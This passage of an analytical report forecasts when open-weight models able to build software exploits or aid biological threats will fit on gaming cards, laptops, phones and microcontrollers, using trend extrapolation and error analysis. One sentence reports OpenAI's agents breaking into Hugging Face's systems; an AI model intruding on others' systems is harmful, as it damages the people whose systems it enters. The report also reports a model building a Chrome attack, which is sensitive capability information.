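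A broader comparison mildly supports Tunguz's claim. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Gemma 4 E4B at 19 and Qwen 2.5 72B at 16 on the same version of its index. Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o have almost the same score on the ECI. This suggests that a phone model roughly matched GPT-4o after about two years, though not on every test. Unlike GPT-4o, the phone model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a user may wait much longer for an answer of the same quality.

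The 450-fold figure is much weaker. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and the estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters in Epoch's data is for the original GPT-4 from 2023. Gemma 4 E4B has 4.5 billion "effective" parameters, but 8 billion when its large lookup tables are included, and the phone has to store those too. With all 8 billion counted, the ratio would be 225 even if GPT-4o were as large as GPT-4.

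Tunguz also claims that similar performance reaches laptops within three to four months. That is close to the lag Epoch reports for open models of any size, but most of the leading open models are too large to run on any laptop.

### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

All these lags come from a period when strong new open-weight models appeared every few months. Some developers have since stopped releasing the weights of their best models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models until at least April 2025, but Epoch AI's data list Meta's 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through a hosted service. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus are also hosted only. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Chinese developers in general seem to be keeping their best models proprietary.

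These developers have a commercial reason to close their models, because any hosting company can sell access to an open model without having paid to train it. Anthropic, which competes with them, notes that investors have begun to worry about how Chinese AI companies will make money.

So far, other developers have filled the gaps. In one week of April 2026, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek released open-weight models that came within eight points of the best closed model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In July, as Tunguz reports, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling with 975 billion. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3.

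For home users, the release of small models matters more than the release of the largest ones. A company can keep its best model closed, use its outputs to train a small model, and publish the small one to attract programmers. Alibaba already publishes models that fit on a gaming card while keeping some larger ones closed. If other companies did the same, the lag for open models of any size would grow, but the lag for models that fit on a gaming card might hardly change.

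Limits on distillation could slow open developers. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies stay close to the frontier by copying the outputs of American models on a large scale and by evading export controls on chips. It estimates that action against both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Cloutier and colleagues are more skeptical that a lead can last, because competitors eventually work out each advance for themselves. American companies can restrict access only to their own models, and once a strong model's weights are public, anyone can distill it into a smaller one. Limits on distillation would therefore delay the first open model with a hazardous skill more than they would delay its spread to home devices.

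China's draft export controls of October 2026 could affect many developers at once, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The effect of the controls depends on how the final rules treat the publication of weights. Officials could hold back models with dangerous capabilities if each release needed government approval, but the supply of open models would continue much as before if open-source releases were exempt or quickly approved. The Chinese government has reasons for either choice, since open models spread Chinese technology abroad but also make it available to rivals and criminals.

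People also disagree about whether developers should publish such models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both arguments have some force, but developers can provide the defensive benefit without publishing immediately, by giving defenders early access.

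The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open-weight models as of August, so American policy placed little pressure on their developers. Many developers in at least two countries release open-weight models, and some will probably keep publishing strong ones for the next year or two. They are less certain to publish models with the most dangerous skills, because a government or a company could hold those back while still allowing other releases.

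## How far cost and efficiency trends can be extrapolated

Forecasting from the rates and lags measured so far means assuming that they will continue for some years. Researchers have tested this assumption on dozens of older technologies, from transistors to beer, and found that simple trend rules predicted costs fairly well, with errors that grew at a calculable rate. The expected error is large for a series only two or three years long, such as capability density, and the calculation leaves out several problems that are common in AI data.

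### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936, Theodore Wright studied the cost of making airplanes and found a pattern that many other products share. Wright's law, the usual form of an experience curve, is

cost = a × X⁻ᵇ

where X is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so each doubling lowers it by a fixed share, the learning rate:

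learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

Engineers even use the formula for products that barely exist yet, such as the magnets and lasers of future fusion power plants in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026). For rockets, *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that launch costs per kilogram fell by 0.34% for each 1% increase in the total payload sent to space, so b is 0.34 and the learning rate is 21%.

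The competing rule generalizes Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. It makes cost depend on time alone:

cost = c × e⁻ᵍᵗ

where c is the starting cost, t is the time in years and g is the yearly rate of decline. Cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much the industry produces.

The two rules can't be told apart while output grows exponentially. If cumulative output is X = X₀eʳᵗ, then t = ln(X/X₀) ÷ r. Putting this into the second formula gives

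cost = c × (X/X₀)^(−g/r)

which is Wright's law with b = g/r. The data for DRAM chips come close to this. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give a yearly decline in cost of 0.446 and yearly growth in cumulative production of 0.634, both in natural logarithms. The ratio is 0.70, and fitting Wright's law directly gives 0.68. Even when yearly production fluctuates, the running total rises smoothly, so it looks much like the passage of time.

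The choice between a Wright-type and a Moore-type rule matters when growth in output changes. Algorithms have no count of units produced, but research effort can be used instead. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, with staff growing 2.3-fold a year and efficiency 2.5-fold. If staff growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a Wright-type rule would eventually lower efficiency growth to about 1.5-fold, while a Moore-type rule would keep it at 2.5-fold. His estimate is too uncertain to decide between the rules, since its 95% interval runs from well under one doubling of efficiency per doubling of research input to two and a half doublings.

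To apply Wright's law, forecasters must also decide what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) points out that they often don't know whether experience with one variant of a technology carries over to others. For home devices, it is similarly unclear whether making high-bandwidth memory for data centers helps manufacturers learn to make cheaper phone memory. The paper also notes that nuclear reactors became more expensive as the world built more of them. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that falling costs can cause production to grow as well as result from that growth, because lower prices lead people to buy more.

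### Testing the rules on old data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules for forecasting technology costs, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. They tested the rules by hindcasting, fitting each one to the data up to some past year and comparing its predictions for later years with what happened. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. Differences in error were about ten times as large between technologies as between rules, so a forecast's accuracy depends much more on the technology than on the rule.

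One of the rules that Nagy and colleagues tested combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. AI forecasters risk the same failure because they often fit several parameters to a short series.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how large the errors in Moore-type forecasts are likely to be. They made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as their theory predicted. But they started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. Their result therefore applies to technologies that are clearly improving, and forecasters can't always know whether a technology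 will continue to do so.

Nagy and colleagues assumed that costs scatter around a fixed trend line, so an unusually high price should soon fall back to it. Farmer and Lafond instead assumed that each shock permanently shifts the level from which later progress continues, and their forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods. Their result is a reason to doubt that memory prices will return to their old trend line after the 2026 shortage, though a shortage is more likely to reverse than most shocks.

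### The error of an extrapolated trend

The theory treats progress as a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm to base 2 of the quantity being forecast, so that one unit is one doubling. Each year,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the true average rate of progress, and nₜ is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation s, independent of the other shocks. The forecaster doesn't know μ, so they use the average of the last m yearly steps, written μ̂. The forecast for T years ahead is yₜ + μ̂T, and its error is

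error = T(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of the next T shocks)

The average of m independent steps has variance s²/m. Multiplying it by T multiplies the variance by T², so the first part of the error has variance s²T²/m. The T future shocks have a total variance of s²T. The first part depends only on past shocks and the second only on future ones, so the variances add:

variance of the error = s²(T + T²/m)

Suppose s is 0.5 doublings a year, the horizon is three years and the forecaster has three years of past data. The variance is 0.25 × (3 + 3) = 1.5, and the standard error is its square root, about 1.2 doublings. With thirty years of past data, the variance is 0.25 × (3 + 0.3) = 0.825 and the standard error is about 0.9 doublings. The table converts such errors into factors, so 1.2 doublings becomes 2.3, which means the outcome could easily be 2.3 times higher or lower than predicted.

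| Horizon | Error with 3 past years | Error with 30 past years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6 doublings (factor 1.5) | 0.5 doublings (factor 1.4) |
| 3 years | 1.2 doublings (factor 2.3) | 0.9 doublings (factor 1.9) |
| 10 years | 3.3 doublings (factor 9.8) | 1.8 doublings (factor 3.5) |

A longer record improves a ten-year forecast far more than a one-year forecast, because a mistake in the yearly rate adds up over the decade, while most of the error over a single year comes from future shocks.

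The real errors are larger, partly because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond found that this roughly doubled the squared error in their data. With their correction, the three-year errors in the example rise to about 1.5 and 1.1 doublings.

The forecaster also has to estimate s. With only three steps to estimate it from, the error has a distribution with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. If we know s is 0.5, the 95% interval for the three-year forecast extends a factor of about 5 in each direction. If 0.5 is only an estimate from those three steps, the interval extends a factor of almost 40. A forecaster with a short record therefore has to use a value of s from other technologies.

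### Capability density and chip prices

The densing law's estimate that models shrink about twelvefold a year is based on 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, but those models don't count as 51 past steps. In a random walk, the estimated rate depends only on the first and last points. Measuring every month instead of every year gives twelve times as many steps, each with one-twelfth of the variance, so the formula gives the same error. The error depends on how long the forecast horizon is relative to the record, which covers a little over two years here.

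The shocks in this series are probably also larger than 0.5 doublings a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had noisier progress, and one of their fitted curves implies an s of about 1.4 doublings at the densing law's rate of improvement. This extrapolates far beyond their data, because the fastest-improving technology in their sample, DNA sequencing, improved only a third as fast. On this estimate, a three-year forecast of capability density has a standard error of 3.7 doublings, or a factor of 13.

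The error is smaller over shorter periods. A model the size of GLM-5 would need 15 months to shrink enough to fit on a top gaming card, and the formula gives an error of about plus or minus two months if s is 0.5 and seven months if s is 1.4. Both errors are small compared with the gap between 15 months and the 13 years implied by tests of factual recall, so choosing the trend that matches the hazardous skill matters far more than the statistical error of either trend.

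Chip prices have much longer records. Farmer and Lafond's DRAM series has 36 yearly steps, and the standard deviation of its yearly changes, s, is 0.55 doublings. A three-year forecast has a standard error of about one doubling, so even with this much data the price could easily be half or twice the forecast. Future shocks account for more than nine-tenths of the forecast's variance, and more past data would not reduce their contribution.

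### Breaks in a trend

The formula assumes that μ stays constant. Farmer and Lafond saw several breaks in their data and did not model them, but any breaks within the test periods contributed to the measured errors. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their test forecasts also improved with more past data, up to 16 years, which would not happen if rates changed often.

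DRAM shows how large the forecast error can be in an exceptional case. Its long-run price fell about tenfold every five years, so a forecaster in 2010 would have expected a 100-fold fall by 2020. At the rate AI Impacts measured after 2010, the price fell only about fivefold over that decade. The forecast would have been wrong by 4.3 doublings, whereas the formula gives a standard error of 2.0 doublings, or 2.6 with the correction for runs of good and bad years.

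A forecaster who suspects a break can use only recent data, but the estimate will be noisier. In the three-year example, three years of data work better than thirty if the rate changed three years ago by more than about 0.3 doublings a year. DRAM slowed by about 0.4 doublings a year, so the shorter record would have been better there. Such a change is hard to recognize from a few noisy points.

Epoch AI tested for a change in trend on its capabilities index, using models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected lines to the 17 models that had set a new record, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break between them. The best fit put the break at April 8, 2024, when the frontier's growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line to the end of 2025 would have predicted a score about 12 points too low, which is roughly ten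 months of progress at the rate since the first reasoning models.

The break is likely to be real, but its date and size are uncertain. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the increase in speed runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The broken line scored better than a single straight one on two standard measures that penalize extra parameters, in about 90% and 80% of resampled datasets. These scores overstate the support for a break, because both measures count the break date as one ordinary parameter even though the researchers searched thousands of dates to find it. Epoch AI also did not compare the broken line with a smooth curve that gradually steepens. Extrapolating such a curve would predict further acceleration, which the broken line does not.

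### Records, saturated tests and sudden gains

Many AI trends follow only the best model at each date. This is right for forecasting when a model will first cross a capability threshold, but it exaggerates how good the best model is. Benchmark scores contain errors, and a model is more likely to set a record if its error is positive. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro in Epoch AI's data implies a standard error of about two points. If ten equally capable models had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about three points too high on average, equivalent to two to three months of frontier progress. A constant bias would not affect the slope of the trend, but the bias grows as developers release more models each year, which makes progress look faster than it is.

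Saturation has the opposite effect, because scores can't rise above 100% and errors in the answer key often set the limit lower. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 50% to 80% in a year. Extending a straight line gives an impossible 110% for the following year, while the same pace on the logit scale gives 94%. A forecaster who reads the smaller gain as a slowdown will put later crossings too far in the future.

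A smooth trend in general ability can also produce a sudden gain on a long, dangerous task. Tadepalli cites a model by Toby Ord in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing per unit of task time. The chance that it completes a task is then

success = 2^(−L/h)

where L is the length of the task for a skilled human and h is the agent's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Take an attack that would need 20 hours of skilled work. With a horizon of 2.5 hours, the agent succeeds in 0.4% of attempts. When the horizon reaches 5 hours it succeeds in 6%, and at 10 hours in 25%. If horizons double every four months, close to the recent rate, the success rate goes from almost nothing to one in four within eight months.

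A tester who ran 100 attempts at the start of that period would most likely see no successes. No successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so GLM-5.2's zero successes on Anthropic's 100 control tasks did not rule out a low success rate. Forecasters can get earlier warning by tracking partial progress, such as how many stages of an attack a model completes.

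### Errors that move together

A forecast of local AI combines several trends, and its combined error depends on how the errors in those trends are related. Suppose one trend has a standard error of 1.2 doublings and another has 0.9. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of 1.2² + 0.9², or 1.5 doublings. If they always move together, it is 2.1. If they always move in opposite directions, it is 0.3.

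In forecasts of local AI, errors in the frontier trend and in the rate at which models shrink tend to add up, because both depend on training methods. Errors in AI progress and in memory prices partly cancel, because spending on data centers speeds up AI progress but also raises memory prices.

Simulations often ignore links between their inputs. Tadepalli runs 200,000 simulations of whether AI research could accelerate itself and draws each of six inputs independently, reasoning that they come from unrelated data sources. But inputs from unrelated sources can still be related. Growth in research staff, for example, probably helps cause growth in efficiency.

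His range for efficiency is also too narrow. He averages the uncertainties of four estimates but doesn't add the disagreement among them, so his 95% interval starts at a factor of 1.5 a year, although one of the four estimates is 1.09. The range matters because efficiency affects his result more than any other input. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

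### Past forecasts that can now be scored

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 forecast of when AI would match human abilities, assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this with a later estimate of 200% a year, a tripling. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at Cotra's rate and 243-fold at the later one, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 65.

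Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. For a five-year forecast from seven years of data, the formula gives a standard error of about 1.5 doublings if s is 0.5. Cotra's forecast missed by four times that. About a third of the miss came from assuming slower progress than the study had measured, which Cotra did partly because she expected narrow benchmarks to be easier to optimize for. The rest came from applying the rate for image classifiers to frontier language models. The formula covers only random variation within one series, so it could not have accounted for either mistake.

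The size of the error depends on which estimate of the true rate of algorithmic progress we use. At 2.5-fold a year, the central estimate for abilities near the frontier, Cotra's forecast was too low by 4.7 doublings. At the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured in cheaply trained models, it was too low by 1.4 doublings, which is within the expected error. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and it turned out to matter a great deal. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

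Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate for tests of general capabilities than for tests of hazardous ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, with results at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on research engineering and difficult mathematics, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking challenges, the best score was 35% when the survey began. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. On the logit scale, they expected only about half of the actual gain. Judging by their written explanations, some had not extended the existing trend, and others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

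The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a higher rating for model autonomy, and 30% for a "high" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. These forecasts have a Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge forecasters by, and the ratings partly reflect OpenAI's caution. But on both Cybench and the biological rating, the forecasters expected hazardous capabilities to arrive later than they did.

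In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a gaming card lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months, which can be treated as a forecast. The best model of this kind in April 2026, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, was 11.9 months behind the frontier on the capabilities index. The estimate held up for general ability, with the lag near the top of the range, although the model's score is uncertain enough that the true lag could fall outside it.

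## A worked forecast, from gaming cards to microcontrollers

GLM-5.3 is a good starting point for forecasting dates, because its weights are public and it came close to the restricted Mythos Preview at building single exploits. If developers keep publishing weights, a model with that skill will most likely fit on a top gaming card around the end of 2027, on an ordinary laptop by mid-2028 and on a phone by the autumn of 2028. Any of these dates could be wrong by a year or more. For biological weapons, the dates depend mostly on whether a model has to store the relevant facts in its weights.

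### The waiting time

Let S₀ be the memory that the starting model's weights need now, and M₀ the memory that a device can give to weights. Suppose that the number of parameters needed for a fixed ability halves every d months and that the device's memory doubles every h months. After t months,

S(t) = S₀ × 2^(−t/d) and M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/h)

The model fits once the two are equal, which happens when S₀/M₀ = 2^(t/d + t/h). Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for t gives

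t = log₂(S₀/M₀) ÷ (1/d + 1/h)

The numerator is the number of halvings needed. The doubling time of capability density is also d, since a model twice as dense needs half the parameters. If the device's memory doesn't grow, 1/h is zero and the waiting time is the number of halvings multiplied by d.

SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports that the files of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3, contain 753 billion parameters. Z.ai's headline figure for the series is 744 billion, but using it would change the forecast dates by about a week at most. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 377 GB. To fit on a 32 GB card, they would have to be 11.8 times smaller, which is 3.6 halvings.

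The table gives the waiting time in months from the end of August 2026, when Z.ai published the weights. The first number in each cell is the wait if device memory stays fixed, and the number in brackets is the wait if it doubles every 60 months.

| Device | Memory for weights | Halvings needed | d = 3.3 months | d = 8 months | d = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top gaming card | 32 GB | 3.6 | 12 (11) | 28 (25) | 43 (36) |
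| Laptop with 16 GB | 10 GB | 5.2 | 17 (16) | 42 (37) | 63 (52) |
| Phone with 12 GB | 6 GB | 6.0 | 20 (19) | 48 (42) | 72 (60) |
| Microcontroller | 8 MB | 15.5 | 51 (49) | 124 (110) | 186 (155) |

Memory on Nvidia's top gaming cards has grown about 15% a year, which means it doubles roughly every 60 months. If that growth continues (h = 60), it shortens the wait by a fraction d ÷ (d + h), which is 5% if d is 3.3 months and 17% if d is 12. Better hardware therefore matters little while models shrink quickly. Given the memory shortage, the numbers that assume fixed memory are probably more realistic for the next two years.

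The card's row gives dates that are slightly too early, because the card also has to hold the text the model is working with. If that text takes 12 GB and the weights get 20 GB, fitting the model on the card takes another 0.7 halvings, which adds two, five or eight months depending on d. At four bits per parameter, 20 GB holds about 40 billion parameters, the limit Epoch AI used for this card.

### Choosing a doubling time

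The shortest doubling time in the table, 3.3 months, comes from the densing law. The eight-month value is close to the 8.4 months it took for the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance to halve. Twelve months is a cautious value for skills that may be hard to train into small models.

Some pairs of small models in Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a 33-billion-parameter model that scored 62% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. Four months later, its 8.2-billion-parameter successor scored 61% and 74%. The parameter count needed for about the same scores had halved twice, taking about two months each time. Both models learned from a much larger DeepSeek model.

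Other pairs suggest a slower rate. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 57% on MMLU-Pro in June 2024, and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B scored 58% in August 2025. The parameter count needed for that score therefore halved 1.8 times in 13 months, or about once every seven months. On GPQA Diamond, however, Hunyuan was far ahead, at 60% compared with 36%. The halving time measured on a test of broad knowledge can thus be several times longer than the one measured on a test of scientific reasoning, even for the same small model.

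These pairs are hand-picked, and the larger model in each may not have been the smallest one possible at the time. In an extreme example from *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk on local AI, Osman (2026) says the dense Qwen 3.6 27B beat Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 two to three months later. Taken literally, this is almost four halvings in under three months. But according to the article accompanying his talk, the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. His comparison of Llama 3 405B with the newer 27-billion-parameter models, which gives one halving about every five months, is more plausible as a trend.

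Six months is a reasonable central estimate for exploit building, with an 80% range of 3 to 12 months. This estimate is slower than the densing law because nobody has yet shown this skill in a model that fits on a gaming card, and because standard benchmark scores may overstate what small models can do.

### A smaller starting model

The first open-weight model to reach a given level of capability is usually larger than necessary, because its developer aimed for the best score rather than the smallest size. Z.ai has already published a smaller model in the same family, GLM-5.3 Flash. The hosting company Vultr lists it at 320 billion parameters, with 18 billion used per token, and describes it as better than GLM-5.2.

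Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports Anthropic's finding that Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This suggests that this kind of work doesn't require the full-size GLM-5.3, though one success doesn't show that Flash matches Mythos Preview across a whole benchmark.

At four bits, Flash takes 160 GB, less than half as much as GLM-5.3. If it were compressed as heavily as the two-bit community copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash, it would take about 91 GB and could fit on a 128 GB laptop today. Nobody has reported whether it could still build exploits after such coarse rounding. If it could, expensive laptops would already have crossed the threshold, as a Mac Studio with 512 GB probably has.

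### Estimates with ranges

The probabilistic forecast starts from Flash's 320 billion parameters. The 80% range for the starting size runs from 140 billion, in case a developer could already have fitted the skill into a smaller model, to about 750 billion, in case Flash is much weaker than GLM-5.3. Uncertainty about compression and context widens the range to 1.3 halvings in either direction. The last column shows how the wait for a gaming card changes if one input moves across its range while the others stay at their medians.

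| Input | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Wait for a gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of density, d | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 9 to 30 months |
| Halvings needed for 20 GB | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 9 to 23 months |
| Doubling time of memory, h | 36 months | 60 months | No growth | 15 to 18 months |

Uncertainty in the doubling time of density causes about three-fifths of the spread in the gaming card forecast, measured as variance in the logarithm of the waiting time. The starting size and memory budget account for most of the rest, and hardware growth for about 1%. For phones, the doubling time's share rises to about four-fifths, because phones require more halvings and any error in the doubling time is repeated in each one.

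Combining the inputs gives the following dates. The calculation uses a lognormal distribution for d and a normal one for the number of halvings, and treats the inputs as independent.

| Device | Memory for weights | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top gaming card | 20 GB | March 2027 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| Laptop with 16 GB | 10 GB | June 2027 | May 2028 | February 2030 |
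| Phone with 12 GB | 6 GB | August 2027 | September 2028 | September 2030 |

Treating starting size and doubling time as independent is a simplification. If a much smaller model could already have the skill, developers have used up some of the easy reductions, and further shrinking may be slower. A low starting size would therefore tend to go with a long doubling time, so the true range may be somewhat narrower. But the input ranges are judgments and could be too narrow, as forecasters' ranges often are.

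Past lags suggest an earlier date than the table's median. Models that fit on a gaming card have trailed the frontier by about ten months in general ability, with a plausible range of five to sixteen. Counting from Mythos Preview in April 2026 gives February 2027, close to the table's 10th percentile, with a range from September 2026 to August 2027. The later median is still preferable for exploit building, because the lag was measured on general benchmarks, which developers of small models can tune for. But a forecaster who trusts the lags more could reasonably move the median for a gaming card to mid-2027.

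All these percentiles assume that some developer will publish a small model with the skill. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody does, because governments or companies withhold such models. The median for a gaming card then moves later by less than two months, but there is no longer a 90th percentile date, because in a tenth of cases no such model is ever published. A policy that only delayed publication would make every date later by the length of the delay.

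### Why the formula fails for microcontrollers

With the same inputs, the formula gives about a one-in-five chance that a model with this skill will fit into 8 MB by the end of 2030. That estimate is not credible, because the formula sets no minimum size for a working model. At four bits per parameter, 8 MB holds 16 million parameters, which is too few to store the facts that many tasks require.

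A large model's vocabulary alone is too big for the chip's memory. SemiAnalysis lists 154,880 tokens for GLM-5.2, with separate tables for reading and writing that each store 6,144 numbers per token. Together the tables contain 1.9 billion parameters. At four bits each, these would take up almost a gigabyte, about 120 times the chip's memory. A smaller model would use fewer tokens and fewer numbers for each, which would leave it less room to represent what each token means.

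There is also little reliable evidence for the densing law at this size. Most of Xiao and colleagues' small reference models scored no better than chance, and the series covers only about five doublings of density. Reaching the microcontroller would take 14 more, even starting from Flash.

A more realistic formula includes a floor, the smallest number of parameters with which any training method could produce the skill. Once models reach the floor, only more memory can bring the skill to smaller chips. Suppose exploit building needs at least a billion parameters, or 500 MB at four bits. An 8 MB chip would need six doublings of memory, which would take 30 years at 60 months per doubling. If memory grew 27% a year, as it did in STMicroelectronics' more powerful chips, it would still take about 17 years. The forecast for microcontrollers would then depend more on hardware growth than on any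 other input.

We don't know where the floor is, but the chance that an unmodified 8 MB microcontroller will reach this threshold by 2030 is well below 1%. But a chip with several gigabytes of added memory would have a memory budget close to a phone's, though it would run the model far more slowly. A floor could also delay phones. If the skill needs at least 20 billion parameters, or 10 GB, a 6 GB budget would have to grow by two-thirds, which would take almost four years at the same rate.

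### A threshold in biology

A model that gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats may depend more on stored facts, so the forecast needs a different starting size and doubling time. No tester has identified the smallest open-weight model above this threshold. A cautious starting point is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz and would take 1,400 GB at four bits. It is not established whether Kimi K3 crosses the threshold, so the table gives waiting times from a past or future crossing rather than dates. Device memory doubles every 60 months.

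| Assumption about the facts | Doubling time, d | Gaming card (20 GB) | Phone (6 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model looks them up in stored documents | 8 months | 3.6 years | 4.6 years |
| In the weights, at the top of Li's interval for recall | 14 months | 5.7 years | 7.3 years |
| In the weights, at Li's central estimate | 35 months | 11 years | 14 years |
| In the weights, with no progress in recall | None | 31 years | 39 years |

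If a model of Kimi K3's size had crossed the threshold in July 2026, then by early 2030 under the first assumption, or late 2037 under the third, a gaming card could run a model that does the same. If the first model were GLM-5.3's size instead, the third date would be about three and a half years earlier. Device memory also matters much more here than for exploit building, shortening the wait by more than a third at Li's central estimate.

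The range runs from under four years to over thirty mainly because we don't know how much of the relevant knowledge a model can look up. No statistical method can settle that without an experiment. Retrieval is likely to supply many of the facts, so the early 2030s is a more plausible date for a gaming card than the 2050s. The threshold is also less certain than the one for exploit building, because laboratory trials have not shown that a model above it lets novices succeed.

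### Other published forecasts

In a mid-2026 talk, Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one 32 GB RTX 5090 in 17 or 18 months, by late 2027. He bases the estimate, which he calls conservative, on the densing law and his own experience of running newer models on old graphics cards. Fitting GLM-5.2's 377 GB into 32 GB takes 3.6 halvings, so his date implies that the memory needed for a given capability halves about every five months. He closed the talk by asking whether the audience should buy a graphics card, and an early date suits his business because his company, Osmantic, helps customers run AI on their own hardware.

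By one measure, his forecast had almost come true within two months. In August, Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on the card at four bits, came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. But a similar score on a general index doesn't show that Qwen matches GLM-5.2 at hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Osman did not name a test, so the date when his forecast comes true could vary by more than a year depending on which one we choose.

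*Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* (Pateder, June 2026) predicts that a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 will fit into 16 GB by early 2029. Pateder extends trends in the Artificial Analysis index for models of different sizes, assumes that open-weight models trail by about four months, and holds laptop hardware fixed. The post is mainly about office work, and its forecast covers only benchmark scores. Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months.

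Anthropic has not published Fable 5's size, so we estimate the implied doubling time using the size of GLM-5.3, which has the same index score. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* gives Fable 5 a score of 60 in mid-2026, and SemiAnalysis reports 60 for GLM-5.3 in August. To fit on a 16 GB laptop with 10 GB for weights, a model of GLM-5.3's size would have to halve in size 5.2 times in about 29 months. That is one halving every five and a half months, or every seven to eight months if we count to Pateder's date for real use.

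In July 2026, the blogger solresol made a forecast by adding up the lags between stages. Solresol estimated that an ability takes 4 to 8 months to pass from frontier models to open-weight ones, another 10 to 20 months to reach consumer graphics cards, and a further 12 to reach office desktops. Mythos-class AI would then run on a consumer card in 2028 or perhaps 2029, and office workers would have a model equal to Fable 5 in late 2029. Solresol has no obvious stake in these dates, though the post advertises a forecasting game. Solresol also admits to a record of predictions that were too conservative.

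solresol predicted that open-weight models capable of cyber warfare would arrive between April and August 2027, but one, GLM-5.3, was released at the end of August 2026. Adding the same 10 to 20 months to that release date gives mid-2027 to spring 2028 for such a model to run on a consumer card. The implied doubling time is about three to six months.

| Forecast | Level and device | Date | Implied doubling time |
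|---|---|---|---|
| Osman | GLM-5.2, 32 GB card | Late 2027 | 5 months |
| Pateder | Fable 5, 16 GB laptop | Early 2029 | 5.5 months (7 to 8 for real use) |
| solresol, from GLM-5.3's release | Mythos class, consumer card | Mid-2027 to spring 2028 | 3 to 6 months |

The three forecasts fall toward the faster end of the 3-to-12-month range used here. They do not independently confirm that range, because they are based on many of the same benchmarks and models.

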